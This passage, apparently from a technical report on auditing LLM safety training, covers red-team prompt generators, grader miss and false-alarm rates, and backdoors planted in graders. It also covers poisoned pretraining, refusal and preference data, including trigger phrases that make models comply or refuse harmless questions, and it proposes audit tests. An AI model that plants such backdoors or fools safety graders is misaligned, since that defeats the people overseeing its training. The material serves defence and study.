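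The choice of test matters even when the generator is strong, as with GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time in one exercise whose scenarios were not part of training. But GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for training, so any type of attack it never writes would be missing from both the training and the exercise. Wallace and colleagues partly address this with attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition, none of which worked on GPT-5.6. Those attacks were fixed, though, and Nasr and colleagues found that people can beat automated search. On a subset of their scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

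Developers may also choose weak training prompts deliberately. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

### The grader

An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but someone or something has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful. If $a$ is the true success rate, $m$ the share of harmful answers that the grader misses and $f$ the share of harmless answers it flags, the reported rate is

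$$\hat a = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

If the true success rate is 20% and the grader misses 95% of harmful answers but flags no harmless ones, the measured rate is 1%. The log then looks the same as in the example with the missing families, even though the generator is sound.

A grader can miss harmful answers even if no one has tampered with it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the answers could raise a grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Deliberate changes to the answers fooled some graders every time. *Position* (2025) adds that a defence whose output filter resembles the grader can score almost perfectly because both miss the same answers.

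A grader's false alarms make a model look weaker than it is, and they can also weaken its training. If the grader determines the generator's reward, the generator can learn to write prompts that cause false alarms, and the model then trains against attacks that never worked. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other graders did little better than chance. The study can't measure how often graders miss harmful answers, since people labelled only flagged ones. Using several graders only partly protects against false alarms, because the study found cases in which nearly all of them agreed and were wrong.

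An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a grader. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a model that screens prompts for toxic content. The model then classified toxic prompts as harmless more than 80% of the time. Model merging, which averages the weights of separately trained graders, nearly eliminated the backdoors in their main experiments.

### Poisoned documents and preferences

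An attacker who cannot reach the generator or grader may still be able to alter the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

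In a second experiment, closer to refusal training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but included examples in which it complied after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally. An attacker who controls only a tiny share of a large refusal dataset could therefore still plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

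Many developers also train on preference data, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of such pairs so that the answer marked as better was hostile to AI. After training, two models favoured the attacker's answer on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, while their scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. The effect on new prompts was more limited.

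Poisoned data can also make a model refuse too often. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model refuse harmless questions on topics the attacker chooses. This problem can't be detected from attack success rates, because a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero. An auditor also needs to measure the share of harmless requests that the model answers, which is the equivalent of clean accuracy.

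### Has anyone tested a tampered generator?

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment in which someone tampered with the prompt generator of a safety-training pipeline. The closest experiment is in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), which tampered with the software that trains a model on human preferences. The user's data was clean and consisted of 6,192 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. The software looked for pairs that contained hate speech, about a quarter of the total, and swapped the better and worse answers in some or all of them. It then used the altered data to train a reward model, which scores answers during the rest of training.

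| Share of hate-speech pairs swapped | Accuracy of DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy of GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 50% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 100% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

The GPT-2 reward model lost less than one percentage point when half the pairs were swapped, which was too little to stand out. Language models trained with the altered reward models generally gave answers that a clean reward model scored lower. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the experiment altered the reward rather than the attacks.

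### Adapting the tests

The following tests adapt the earlier ones to language models, but nobody has tried them against deliberate tampering.

- **Known answers.** The auditor keeps several older models with known weaknesses, each to a different family of attacks, and checks that the generator finds them. The grader gets a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled.
- **A reference generator.** At saved points in training, an independently built generator attacks the same model with the same number of queries. People also attack the finished model. The auditor compares success rates for each family.
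- **Answers graded harmless.** People read a random sample of these, because a grader's misses appear nowhere else. If 2% are in fact harmful, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.
- **Hashes.** The team records hashes of the stored prompts, the generator's weights and instructions, the validity rules and the grader. For latent training, it also records the layers and the limit on each change.
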